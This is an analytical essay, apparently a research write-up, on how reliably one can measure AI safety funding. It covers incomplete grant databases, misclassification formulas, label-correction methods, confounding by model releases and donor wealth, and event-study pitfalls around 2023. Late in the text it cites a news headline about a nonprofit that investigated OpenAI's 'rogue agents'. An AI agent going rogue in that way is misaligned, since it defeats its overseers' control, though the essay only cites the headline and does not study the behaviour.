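Some of the fund's money also has little to do with AI. The first round of 2023 included $1.16 million for an organisation that plans how to feed people after disasters, $700,000 for a laboratory team working on meiosis and $315,000 for an institute that promotes new cities with their own rules. Together these grants made up 11% of the round. In 2024 the Initiative Committee gave $1 million to the Signal Foundation, whose president, Meredith Whittaker, has called extinction talk a ghost story. Counting the fund's whole total as money for reducing extinction risk would include that grant.

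Most of the grants listed on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage have a stated purpose that begins with "General support", so a coder has to look up each organisation and decide what it mainly does. One analyst who did this for 89 recipients in 2025 concluded that between 82% and 89% of the money went to AI. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, but it applies to only one year.

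### Missing, early and repeated money

Public lists leave out a lot. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database lacks a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research organisation, as well as more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for a mathematicians' institute. These omissions total at least $240 million, while the two funds in the table above list only $286.9 million for 2026. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the public list shows for the whole year.

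Missing grants have already misled at least one analyst. During 2025, Jacco, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, compiled the effective altruism movement's grants, and the first version showed a steady decline since 2022. Jacco then learned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. After adding estimates for unpublished grants and several more funders, Jacco wrote that the new data contradicted the decline. The additions mostly covered 2024 and 2025, so Jacco also warned that those years were much less comparable with earlier ones.

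Missing records can also make a real shift look smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety until it closed in August 2026, lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million in its public database, but its managers' chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The two match to the dollar for 2025, so about $4 million of the missing money seems to come from before then. The database therefore understates how sharply the fund's giving fell, from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million.

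Recorded totals for past years can also change. Coefficient Giving's list for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund showed $97.0 million for 2025, then $85.0 million two weeks later, nine months after the year had ended. Manifund suggests that the funder had changed the dates or categories of some grants. In the field-history dataset, moving a single $4 million governance award from January 2023 to December 2022 would make the two years about equal, although the recorded rise from $10.3 million in 2022 to $18.4 million in 2023 looks like a response to the warnings. The funder may also have decided on such an award before either date.

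Multi-year awards distort the timing further. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. This was more than double its support over the previous four years, so average annual support rose at least 2.7-fold, from less than $8.5 million to $22.7 million. A database that records the whole award in 2026 shows at least an eightfold jump, followed by two years with no funding. The awards to Epoch, Redwood and Resolution total about $298 million, nearly a third of the $1 billion expected for 2026.

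Recording the full sum on the award date is the right way to study when a funder made its decision, while spreading it over the life of the grant is better for studying how much work the field could pay for. A dataset that mixes the two methods can show a shift that comes only from how the grants were recorded.

The field-history dataset also counts four announced government budgets as grants: £100 million for Britain's AI safety taskforce, £59 million for a programme of its research agency ARIA, C$50 million over five years for Canada's safety institute, and A$29.9 million over four years for Australia's. Of the dataset's $764 million, about $339 million comes from governments and $415 million from philanthropy. Without the four budgets, government money falls to about $84 million. The finding that governments overtook private donors after 2023 may still be true, but it is based on comparing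 what governments planned to spend with what donors awarded.

Pledges are less reliable than budgets. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million at its launch and gave named AI safety projects $18.7 million before FTX collapsed. Manifund's digest reports that the Navigation Fund once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but that this seems not to have materialised. According to the same digest, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026, approved more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. A table of AI funding for 2026 could include any of these three numbers.

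Where a funder publishes nothing, Trace uses a guess. It puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent projects, at $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. Individual grants make up only 9% of its all-time total for this fund. These guesses help in judging the size of the field, but they can't show whether grants came before or after a summit.

Adding up funders' grant lists counts some money twice, because some recipients make grants of their own. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot has made $9.15 million of small grants. As regranting spreads, the double counting grows, and the field seems to grow faster than it does.

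### The arithmetic of misclassification

If every grant is in the database with the right date and amount, and only the labels contain errors, two numbers describe those errors. Sensitivity is the share of the money in a category that is labeled as belonging to it. The false-positive rate is the share of the money outside the category that is given the same label.

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

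Suppose a funder spends 5% of a $1 billion portfolio, or $50 million, on extinction risk from AI. Before some event, the labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%, so they correctly include $40 million of the $50 million and wrongly add $28.5 million of the other $950 million. The observed total is $68.5 million, or 6.9% of the portfolio. After the event, sensitivity is 95% and the false-positive rate is 6%, so the labels correctly include $47.5 million and wrongly add $57 million. The observed total is now $104.5 million, or 10.5%. The observed share has grown by about half, although the funder's actual spending has not changed.

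Better sensitivity accounts for $7.5 million of the $36 million increase. The other $28.5 million comes from false positives, which matter more because 95% of the money lies outside the category. In a small category, wrongly including grants distorts the total far more than missing them does.

A framing event could plausibly cause an apparent shift by changing how people write about grants. An organisation that taught a course on secure machine learning in 2022 might describe the same course in 2024 as reducing catastrophic risk, because funders and journalists now use those words. An AI model that reads the description would then tag the course differently, and the data would seem to show that the statement had changed the grants themselves.

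If we know the error rates, we can turn the formula around:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This gives (6.85 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 5%, before the event and (10.45 − 6) ÷ (95 − 6), also 5%, after it. But an analyst who had checked the labels only in 2022 would apply the old error rates to the new figure, get (10.45 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 9.7%, and report that the share had almost doubled.

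Classification error is much less dangerous when it stays constant over time. If sensitivity stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 3%, a rise in the true share from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 6.9% to 10.7%. The observed change is always the true change multiplied by 0.77, the difference between the two rates, so it is too small but has the right sign, and it is zero when the true share doesn't change. Error that changes at the event date can create a false shift or hide a real one. If the true share doubles from 5% to 10% while sensitivity falls from 80% to 45%, the observed share rises only from 6.9% to 7.2%.

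The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates. If the false-positive rate after the event were 5% instead of 6%, the corrected share would be 6.1%; at 7%, it would be 3.9%. Estimating a 6% rate to within one percentage point would require checking by hand about 2,200 grants that do not belong in the category. A pool as small as Trace's would require fewer, but still well over a thousand.

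### When names change

Organisations often rename their programmes, and each new name can change the share of relevant grants that a label captures. In March 2025 Berger listed Open Philanthropy's AI grants under Potential Risks from Advanced AI. By 2026 most of them appeared under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. A search for the old name will find no recent grants, and anyone who joins the two into one series has to check whether the new fund also took in grants that other teams used to make.

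Some AI organisations and programmes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports research, has renamed its AI Safety Science programme Science of Trustworthy AI. A keyword search for "AI safety" would match all three old names but none of the new ones, so their funding would seem to have left the field.

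Programmes also move between organisations. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its grants for career changes to BlueDot. Similar people can still get similar grants, but BlueDot now keeps the records, and its public list is incomplete. On 1 November Manifund found 851 entries on that list, although BlueDot reported 1,181 grants from its small-grants programme alone.

Grantees also change fields. The analyst who sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recipients looked only at their work in the past two years, because many earlier grantees had since moved into AI. That was sensible for a single year, but using recipients' recent work to classify the whole series would count a 2019 grant for work on nuclear war as an AI grant if the recipient later changed fields. This would overstate AI funding in the early years and hide real growth.

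### Is interpretability as poorly funded as it looks?

The field-history dataset records only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, against $326.1 million for fieldbuilding. Its compiler compared each direction's funding with its number of research papers and found about 37 times as many interpretability papers as expected from the funding. Funders may have neglected a promising line of research, or the interpretability grants may be recorded under other categories.

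The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists support the second explanation. Its second round of 2023 includes seven grants, worth $412,600 in total, to recipients with "interpretability" in their names. The same round gave $455,400 to Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks. The main round of 2024 gave Timaeus another $343,000 and a total of $207,000 to Decode Research and Simplex, two more interpretability groups. These two rounds gave about $1.4 million, most of it from one donor, which is more than the dataset records for interpretability from all funders in all years combined.

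Other interpretability money is probably included in the large categories. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, count as fieldbuilding even when the trainees work on interpretability. General support for a laboratory with several research lines is classified by what the coder thinks is its main work. The dataset also has $83.6 million in entries with no specific safety direction, mostly because they cover mixed technical work.

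If 2% of the fieldbuilding money and 5% of the unassigned money supported interpretability, that would add $6.5 million and $4.2 million, bringing the interpretability total to $11.7 million. The gap between papers and money would shrink from 37-fold to about threefold, and the label's sensitivity in the formula would be 9%. The 2% and 5% are guesses, and the fieldbuilding money includes the £100 million British taskforce, which may have spent little on interpretability. Still, the tiny figure for interpretability is mostly an artefact of classification. A threefold gap might be real, but someone would have to read the grants to find out.

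### How to repair the labels

The first remedy is a fixed codebook, a written set of rules that coders apply in the same way to every year's grants. It should classify each grant by what the money paid for, as people described it at the time, rather than by the programme's name. It should have separate columns for the kind of harm, the kind of work and the kind of money, so that coders can count a training grant as both fieldbuilding and interpretability and don't add pledges to payments.

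Mixed grants need a range instead of a single label. For the 2025 recipients, the analyst counted at least $28.2 million for AI, including only organisations that mainly do AI work, and at most $30.6 million, including those that do any. A shift that appears with both the minimum and the maximum does not depend on how anyone divided the mixed grants, but interpretability falls well short of this test.

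Someone other than the coders should first remove the dates and the funder's name from each grant description, because a coder who knows that a policy grant came two weeks after the Bletchley summit may see extinction risk in it. Two people should then code each grant separately. Their raw agreement can be high by chance. If both put 5% of grants into a category at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders reached. If both used the category for 5% of grants and agreed on 95% of all grants, their kappa would be only about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

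Thousands of descriptions are a lot of reading, which is why Manifund used AI models. Statisticians have developed ways to use cheap machine labels and correct them with a smaller hand-checked sample. One is prediction-powered inference. To estimate a share, it takes the machine's share for the whole database and adds the average difference between hand labels and machine labels in the sample:

corrected share = machine share + average of (hand label − machine label)

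A label is 1 if the grant belongs in the category and 0 if it doesn't. In the period after the event, the machine labels put 10.45% of grants, counted by number instead of dollars, in the category. People check 400 of these grants at random and find that 20 belong there, but the machine had labelled 42. The average difference between the human and machine labels is (20 − 42) ÷ 400, or −5.5 percentage points, so the corrected share is just under 5%. The sample has to come from the same period, because using one from before the event would mean subtracting only 1.85 points, which would leave a false rise to 8.6%.

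Machine labels may not make the estimate more precise. In this example, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, but using only the 400 hand labels would give a margin of 2.1 points. The machine makes so many mistakes that correcting them adds more noise than its labels remove. If the machine had a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the margin for the corrected share would shrink to 0.7 points. Some versions of the method weight the machine labels by their accuracy, so that poor labels count for little.

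Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea for each grant, which makes it possible to run a regression on the results. Grants that nobody checks keep their machine label. For a grant that someone checks, the corrected label is

corrected label = machine label + (hand label − machine label) ÷ chance of a check

Suppose people check one grant in ten at random, and the machine has wrongly put ten grants in the category. On average, nine of them go unchecked and keep the label 1, while the checked one gets 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1, or −9. The ten labels add up to zero, which is correct because none of these grants belongs in the category. A label of −9 means nothing for a single grant, but averages and regressions that use these labels come out right whatever mistakes the machine makes. This holds even if its mistakes changed in May 2023, as long as people checked grants from before and after.

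Researchers can give some grants a higher chance of being checked than others, as long as they set those chances in advance. This suits AI safety funding, where a few awards hold much of the money. People could check every grant above $20 million and one in ten of the others. They would then catch any wrong tag on the $160 million for Resolution without having to check all of the thousands of small grants.

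Correcting labels cannot restore grants that are missing from the database, which for Coefficient Giving in 2026 total at least $240 million. An analyst can add awards that the funder has announced elsewhere, but funders are more likely to announce large grants than small ones, and recent grants are easier to find than old ones. The comparison is therefore worth running both with and without these additions, and a shift is worth trusting only if it appears both times.

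## How do capability releases and donor wealth confound the comparison?

Even a complete, accurately labelled list of grants would not explain why AI safety funding rose after 2022. GPT-4 came out shortly before the extinction statement, and a new model can lead to more grants in several ways that do not involve the statement. The release is a confounder because it influenced both the warnings and the grants. The two could have risen together even if the warnings had moved no money.

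### From a new model to a grant

A causal graph is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In a graph of AI safety funding, at least five chains of arrows start at a capability release and end at a grant:

- The model does something funders did not expect, so they raise their estimate of the risk and give more.
- The model alarms researchers, who publish warnings, and the warnings move funders.
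- The model gets the public interested in AI. Politicians start to listen to policy advice, and funders pay for more of it.
- The model draws people into the field. More of them apply with good projects, and funders approve more grants without changing their minds about anything.
- The model raises the value of AI companies, so donors who own shares in them have more to give.

People who credit evidence for the growth in AI safety funding think it changed funders' estimates of the risk, while people who credit framing think public warnings drove the growth. Neither side says much about other causes, such as capability releases and donor wealth. The causes also affect each other, since warnings make more people interested in AI, and grants pay some of the people who later write warnings.

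Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) links releases to money unusually directly. It opens by predicting that 2025 would bring the most capable AI system in history, perhaps several times over, but adds that this would take only "the same steady progress" as in the previous few years. A funder learns little from a release it expected, so the call may reflect an estimate of the risk that Open Philanthropy had held for some time.

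Growth in the number of applicants could have a large effect on funding. Berger estimated in 2024 that the set of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had been growing by around 50% a year because more people were working on these risks, though he thought the growth might be slowing. At that rate, a funder whose standards and beliefs stayed the same would give 3.4 times as much after three years. That could explain a good part of the sevenfold growth in Open Philanthropy's grants between 2019 and 2022, but not all of it.

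Someone has to have time to assess applications before they can become grants. Open Philanthropy only doubled its catastrophic-risk staff over those three years, and Berger acknowledged that it therefore could not take up every opportunity that appeared as AI risk became more salient. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants there, also wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held his area back, though he added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If slow hiring delayed the grants, some of the money prompted by the events of spring 2023 went out a year or two later, after the release of newer models that confound the comparison again.

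### An attempt to adjust for interest in AI

Joy Buolamwini had asked whether talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. In late 2023 a researcher who worked in AI governance tried to answer that question by separating the effect of such talk from that of general interest in AI. The researcher admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

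The causal model has three measured variables, all based on Google searches since 1 January 2022. General interest in AI influences both interest in extinction risk and interest in some other topic, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in extinction risk may also directly influence interest in the other topic, which is the effect the researcher wanted to estimate. In the model, each variable also has unmeasured causes, which are assumed to be independent of one another. If that assumption holds, the researcher can compare periods with the same general interest in AI and check whether searches for the other topic fell when searches about extinction rose.

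The researcher estimated the effect for 14 topics, campaigners and organisations. The numbers below are in standard deviations, which measure how much each series normally varies. The last column compares interest after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 with interest between ChatGPT's launch and that burst.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
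|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 effects. Of the other four, two are negative and two are positive. All are fairly small, since an effect of 0.3 would move a topic from its median level of interest to about its 62nd percentile. The largest negative effect, for "copyright", is the least informative because, as the researcher acknowledged, people search for that word for many reasons unrelated to AI.

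As a check, the researcher ran the same model on people who warn about extinction, since extinction talk should lead people to search for them. Most of the estimates were positive: 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 0.2 for the physicist Max Tegmark and 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in Time magazine for shutting AI development down. The researcher found this reassuring, but the estimates seem suspiciously low. If the model shows hardly any increase in searches for Yudkowsky, one of the most famous of these people, it may also be missing real effects on searches for Buolamwini or Whittaker.

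The study also examined grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms, to three organisations: Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, and AI for the People.

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
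| Ford, DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |
| Ford, AI for the People | $300,000 | none listed |
| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $500,000 over 2 years |
| MacArthur, DAIR | $1.00 million over 2 years | none listed |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years |

Extinction talk did not cause these funders to abandon the field. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $114,000 to $443,000 a year. But the grants together rose only 7%, from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023, while interest in AI grew sharply. Without the extinction debate, they might have risen much more, or not at all.

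The dates are also a problem, because Ford made its 2023 grants in August, two or three months after the extinction statement, and may have decided on them before it. The researcher did not know when in 2023 MacArthur made its grants, and conceded that broad shifts in opinion may take longer than a few months to reach grantmakers. All three recipients are also fairly prominent, so the table cannot show whether less prominent groups lost out.

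The researcher said that the causal model was inaccurate and missing likely confounders, and that each piece of evidence was weak on its own. That seems fair. The grants still make an immediate collapse in funding for present harms implausible, which was the study's most modest conclusion.

### What the adjustment removes

Adjusting for general interest in AI helps account for the interest GPT-4 created, but the extinction statement, which was on front pages around the world, also made people interested in AI. If the statement moved money partly by raising that interest, the adjustment removes that part of its effect.

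Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point on an index of public interest in AI leads to $2 million of extra grants, because politicians respond and more people apply. An extinction statement raises the index by 10 points and also sways some funders directly, which adds another $15 million. A new model raises the index too, and for each point it adds, funders give another $0.5 million directly because they treat the model as evidence of risk.

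| Month | Interest from the new model | Total interest | Extra grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement, no new model | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Statement and a strong model | 30 | 40 | $110 million |
| No statement, equally strong model | 30 | 30 | $75 million |
| No statement, even stronger model | 40 | 40 | $100 million |

The statement's true effect is $35 million, the difference between the two months with equally strong models. Comparing the month of the statement with the quiet month gives $110 million, but most of that is due to the model. Adjusting for interest means comparing the two months in which the index stood at 40, which gives only $10 million.

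The adjusted figure is too low for two reasons. It omits the $20 million that the statement brought in by raising interest in AI. It is also a further $5 million too low because a month without a statement could reach the same level of interest only if it had a stronger model, which gave funders more evidence of risk. Statisticians call this second error collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from the statement and the model meet at interest in AI.

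The comparison should hold the strength of the new model constant. That requires a month when a model as striking as GPT-4 came out without prominent warnings. GPT-4's own release doesn't qualify, because the pause letter followed it almost at once.

An experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter decides who sees the warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits, or to read no headlines. In two of the experiments, the headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

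The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Concern rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. That drop, which seemed to give the critics some support, did not recur in the third and largest experiment. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025), a commentary on the study, argues that worrying about one harm from AI usually does not make people worry less about another.

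This is good evidence about the public but limited evidence about grants. A survey respondent can worry more about every risk at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to take money from one programme to give it to another. The participants had also lived through a year of real headlines about extinction, so even those who saw no headlines in the experiment had probably come across the idea before.

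### Donors got poorer, then richer

Donor wealth is easier to adjust for than interest in AI, because an extinction statement probably has little effect on share prices. But donor wealth has swung enough to affect the comparison.

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, and Berger attributed much of the fall to the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had recovered about half of the loss. If its assets were 100 at the end of 2021, they were about 50 a year later and about 75 in early 2024, so they grew by half over a period that included GPT-4, the extinction statement and Bletchley. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that the assets of Good Ventures, its largest funder, had risen roughly another 50% since the end of 2023, which would put them at about 112. It gave this growth as one reason for increasing its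 spending across all its areas.

Wealth alone doesn't explain the spending plans, though. In early 2024, Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, even though its assets were still a quarter below their level at the end of 2021.

A donor's loss of wealth should affect some causes more than others. Open Philanthropy tries to fund every grant whose expected good per dollar clears a bar, and it raises the bar when it has less money. Berger said that its global health opportunities cluster near the bar, while the catastrophic-risk ones are spread out, with some far above it. Suppose a funder spends $100 million on AI safety grants that do 30 units of good per dollar and $200 million on health grants that do 10 to 12. If its budget halves, it should keep all the AI safety grants and cut health to $50 million. A researcher who looked only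 at the AI safety grants could not tell that the budget had changed.

Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar for global health by about a factor of two, partly because assets had fallen, but after FTX collapsed it also raised its bar for catastrophic risks.

Comparing AI safety with the rest of Coefficient Giving's portfolio gives a rough idea of how much donor wealth mattered in 2025. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion that year, more than 50% above its 2024 total. AI safety rose from $168 million to $351 million, so everything else must have grown by roughly 30%. At that rate, AI safety would have reached about $218 million. Something specific to AI therefore seems to account for around $130 million of the $183 million increase.

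That is probably an underestimate, because health grants should respond more strongly to wealth than AI safety grants do, and because Coefficient Giving says that cuts in government aid also created more opportunities in its other work. But the $130 million could have come from new evidence, framing, better applicants or new donors who care about AI, and this comparison cannot separate them.

### Money from the AI companies themselves

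Since 2025, it has become harder to treat donor wealth and capability releases as separate causes, because the expected donors own the companies that release the models. In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), Berger said he expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to US philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares and donors gave away 10% of their assets each year. The projection comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the philanthropic assets at roughly $370 billion. If 2.5% of that $40 billion went to AI safety, it would match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to the field in 2026.

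Little of the money donors make from AI may go to AI safety. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a commentary by someone who runs a global health fund, argues that AI wealth now determines how much is spent on bed nets as well. Coefficient Giving did not mention AI shares, but it wrote that much of the future funding it anticipated depended on "some extremely volatile assets". It was therefore giving more because of money it did not yet have, which a chart of grants against donors' current wealth would not show.

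Anthropic's early commitments are also spread across several causes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists four: $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, $50 million for charities around San Francisco, and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is clearly AI safety funding, and it makes up 9% of the four combined.

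### Does the autumn 2026 sell-off offer a test?

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but the evidence that AI is dangerous did not obviously weaken. If AI safety grants now fall, that would suggest that donor wealth had been driving them. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) had already argued that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger.

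It's a tempting test, but I doubt...

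## What can an event study of the extinction statement and Bletchley show?

Economists use event studies to estimate an event's effect by subtracting what they would have expected without it from what happened. The sell-off of autumn 2026, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all have dates, so the method could be applied to funding around each of them. But it suits grants much less well than share prices, which move every day, and 2023 was a particularly bad year for it because so much happened within a few weeks.

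### How an event study works

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) is a good example of an event study in its usual setting, the stock market. It tests whether the release of a new AI model raises the prices of the shares that had been most sensitive to AI over the previous 13 weeks.

An analyst first fixes the event dates, in this case the dates of 29 releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The analyst then chooses a window, the days in which the event could have moved the price. This study uses three windows, and the longest runs from the day of the release to five trading days after it.

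The analyst then estimates the expected path, in this study from trading between 250 and 30 days before each release. The simplest version uses how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a share normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of a release and the share rises 4%, the abnormal change is the 2.5% above the expected rise. The analyst then tests whether the average abnormal change across all the releases is larger than chance would produce. In this study, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed ones around major releases.

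The same steps apply to a funder. The event is the statement of 30 May 2023, and the window has to be long, perhaps a year, because funders take months to investigate grants. The expected path is what the funder would have given without the statement, which is very hard to estimate.

Open Philanthropy's grants for global catastrophic risks grew sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, or about 91% a year, and then hardly increased in 2023. An analyst who extends the earlier growth expects 2023 grants to be 1.91 times those of 2022. If grants stayed level, the abnormal change is −48%, as if that year's warnings had cut funding almost in half. An analyst who expects no growth gets an abnormal change of zero. I wouldn't trust either number. Berger reports that the organisation had paused new commitments in this area and lifted the pause early in 2023, which should have raised grants with or without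 the extinction statement.

### Why the standard regression fails

With records from many funders, an analyst would normally put them all into one regression. *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* (2025) counts more than thirty papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that used an event study or a close relative. For grants, the usual form would be

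gᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ δₖDₖᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here g is what funder i gives in quarter t. The funder effect, α, is that funder's usual level of giving. The time effect, γ, captures whatever changes all funders' giving in the same quarter, such as a stock market boom. D equals 1 when quarter t is k quarters after the event for funder i, and 0 otherwise, and ε is noise. The analyst wants to estimate the event-time coefficients, δ, where δ₀ is the effect in the quarter of the event, δ₁ the effect one quarter later, and so on. Analysts leave out the quarter just before the event, so every δ is a difference from that quarter.

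The extinction statement came out on the same day for every funder, so event time zero is the second quarter of 2023 for all of them. δ₀ and the time effect for that quarter therefore appear in the regression only as a sum. Suppose funders A and B each give $5 million more than usual in that quarter. The regression fits perfectly whether the statement added $5 million and nothing else mattered, something else added the $5 million and the statement did nothing, or the statement added $25 million while something else cut giving by $20 million.

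Adding more funders doesn't separate the statement's effect from the time effect for that quarter, because each funder's data only show the sum of the two. Software will often drop one of them and print an estimate anyway. An analyst can also remove the time effects on purpose, but the estimate then includes the effects of everything else that happened that quarter.

Staggered dates are not enough on their own. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves that the full set of δ coefficients has no unique solution if every unit eventually experiences the event. In its example, one group experiences the event in period 2 and another in period 4, and each group's outcome equals the number of periods since its event. The event could have an effect that grows by one each period, or it could have no effect, with both groups rising by one each period anyway and the earlier group starting two points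 higher. The design needs some funders that never experienced the event, and it is hard to name a large funder that missed the extinction statement.

Renewals cause another problem. A grant in 2023 is often a renewal of one from 2020, so a funder's giving depends on its past giving as well as on its usual level. *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* points out that the standard regression leaves out past outcomes, and so assumes that the funder and time effects account for all the persistence in the data.

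### The crowded calendar of 2023

Even a perfect regression could not separate events that fall in the same period. The table adds money and model releases to the warnings.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opens a $20 million call for AI safety research | 1 |
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce on large AI models | 1 |
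| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Anthropic releases Claude 1 | 1 |
| 22 March | Pause letter | 1 |
| 24 April | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million | 2 |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | 2 |
| 11 July | Anthropic releases Claude 2 | 3 |
| 25 October | AI companies announce an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million | 4 |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 4 |
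| 31 October | NSF announces $10.9 million of awards from its February call | 4 |
| 1 November | The Bletchley summit opens, and ten foundations pledge more than $200 million for work on present harms | 4 |
| 3 November | xAI releases its first Grok model | 4 |

GPT-4 and the pause letter came out eight days apart, so neither quarterly nor monthly data can separate their effects. Daily data could in principle, but no funder investigates and approves a normal grant in eight days.

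The British taskforce is the clearest example of funding that could be mistaken for a response to the extinction statement. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* is dated 24 April, 36 days before the statement, and describes the taskforce as announced the month before, so the money cannot be a response to the statement. But both fall in the second quarter, so in quarterly data the £100 million would appear where a response would. Monthly data would avoid this if the compiler took the date from the April document. A later press release, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, repeats the same initial £100 million, and anyone who used its date would place the money after the statement.

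The April announcement doesn't read much like a response to fears of extinction either. The government said the money would go into infrastructure for large AI models and into buying AI for public services. It spoke of economic growth, "sovereign" capabilities and making Britain a science superpower, as well as safety. The taskforce later became Britain's AI Safety Institute. The warnings of that summer could not have affected the size of the budget, but they may well have affected how the government used it. An event study of amounts would wrongly attribute the £100 million to the statement and miss the change of purpose the statement might have caused.

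An event study works even less well for the autumn. Between 25 October and 1 November, companies, a government agency and foundations announced about $221 million for work on AI, leaving aside the new safety institutes. About 90% of that was the foundations' pledge to address present harms. An event study of all AI money would therefore find that Bletchley, a summit mostly about catastrophic risk, mainly raised spending on present harms. An event study of safety money alone would find a rise of about $21 million, but half of that came from a programme that NSF had opened eight months before. The rest was the companies' fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes as a joint effort by AI developers and philanthropic partners. Four rival companies and their partners are unlikely to have put that together in the week before the summit.

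Some of this bunching is probably deliberate. Organisations like to announce things when reporters are already covering the subject, so a summit can pull announcements into one week without adding any money. An analyst can check by totalling the funding announced over a year instead of a week, since announcements that merely moved should leave a gap before or after. But a year-long window around Bletchley also includes the extinction statement and the release of several new models.

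The sensible approach is to treat the cluster as a single event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the governance announcements of October 2023 and finds no significant change in the risk of deepfake incidents afterwards (p = 0.377). A similar study of grants could estimate the combined effect of that autumn's events on funding, but not the separate effect of the summit.

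### When did the funder decide?

People can also respond to an event before it happens, which economists call anticipation. Britain announced in June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, that it would host a summit on AI safety, so funders had about five months to prepare for Bletchley. The months before Bletchley, which an analyst would use as a baseline unaffected by events, therefore also follow the statement.

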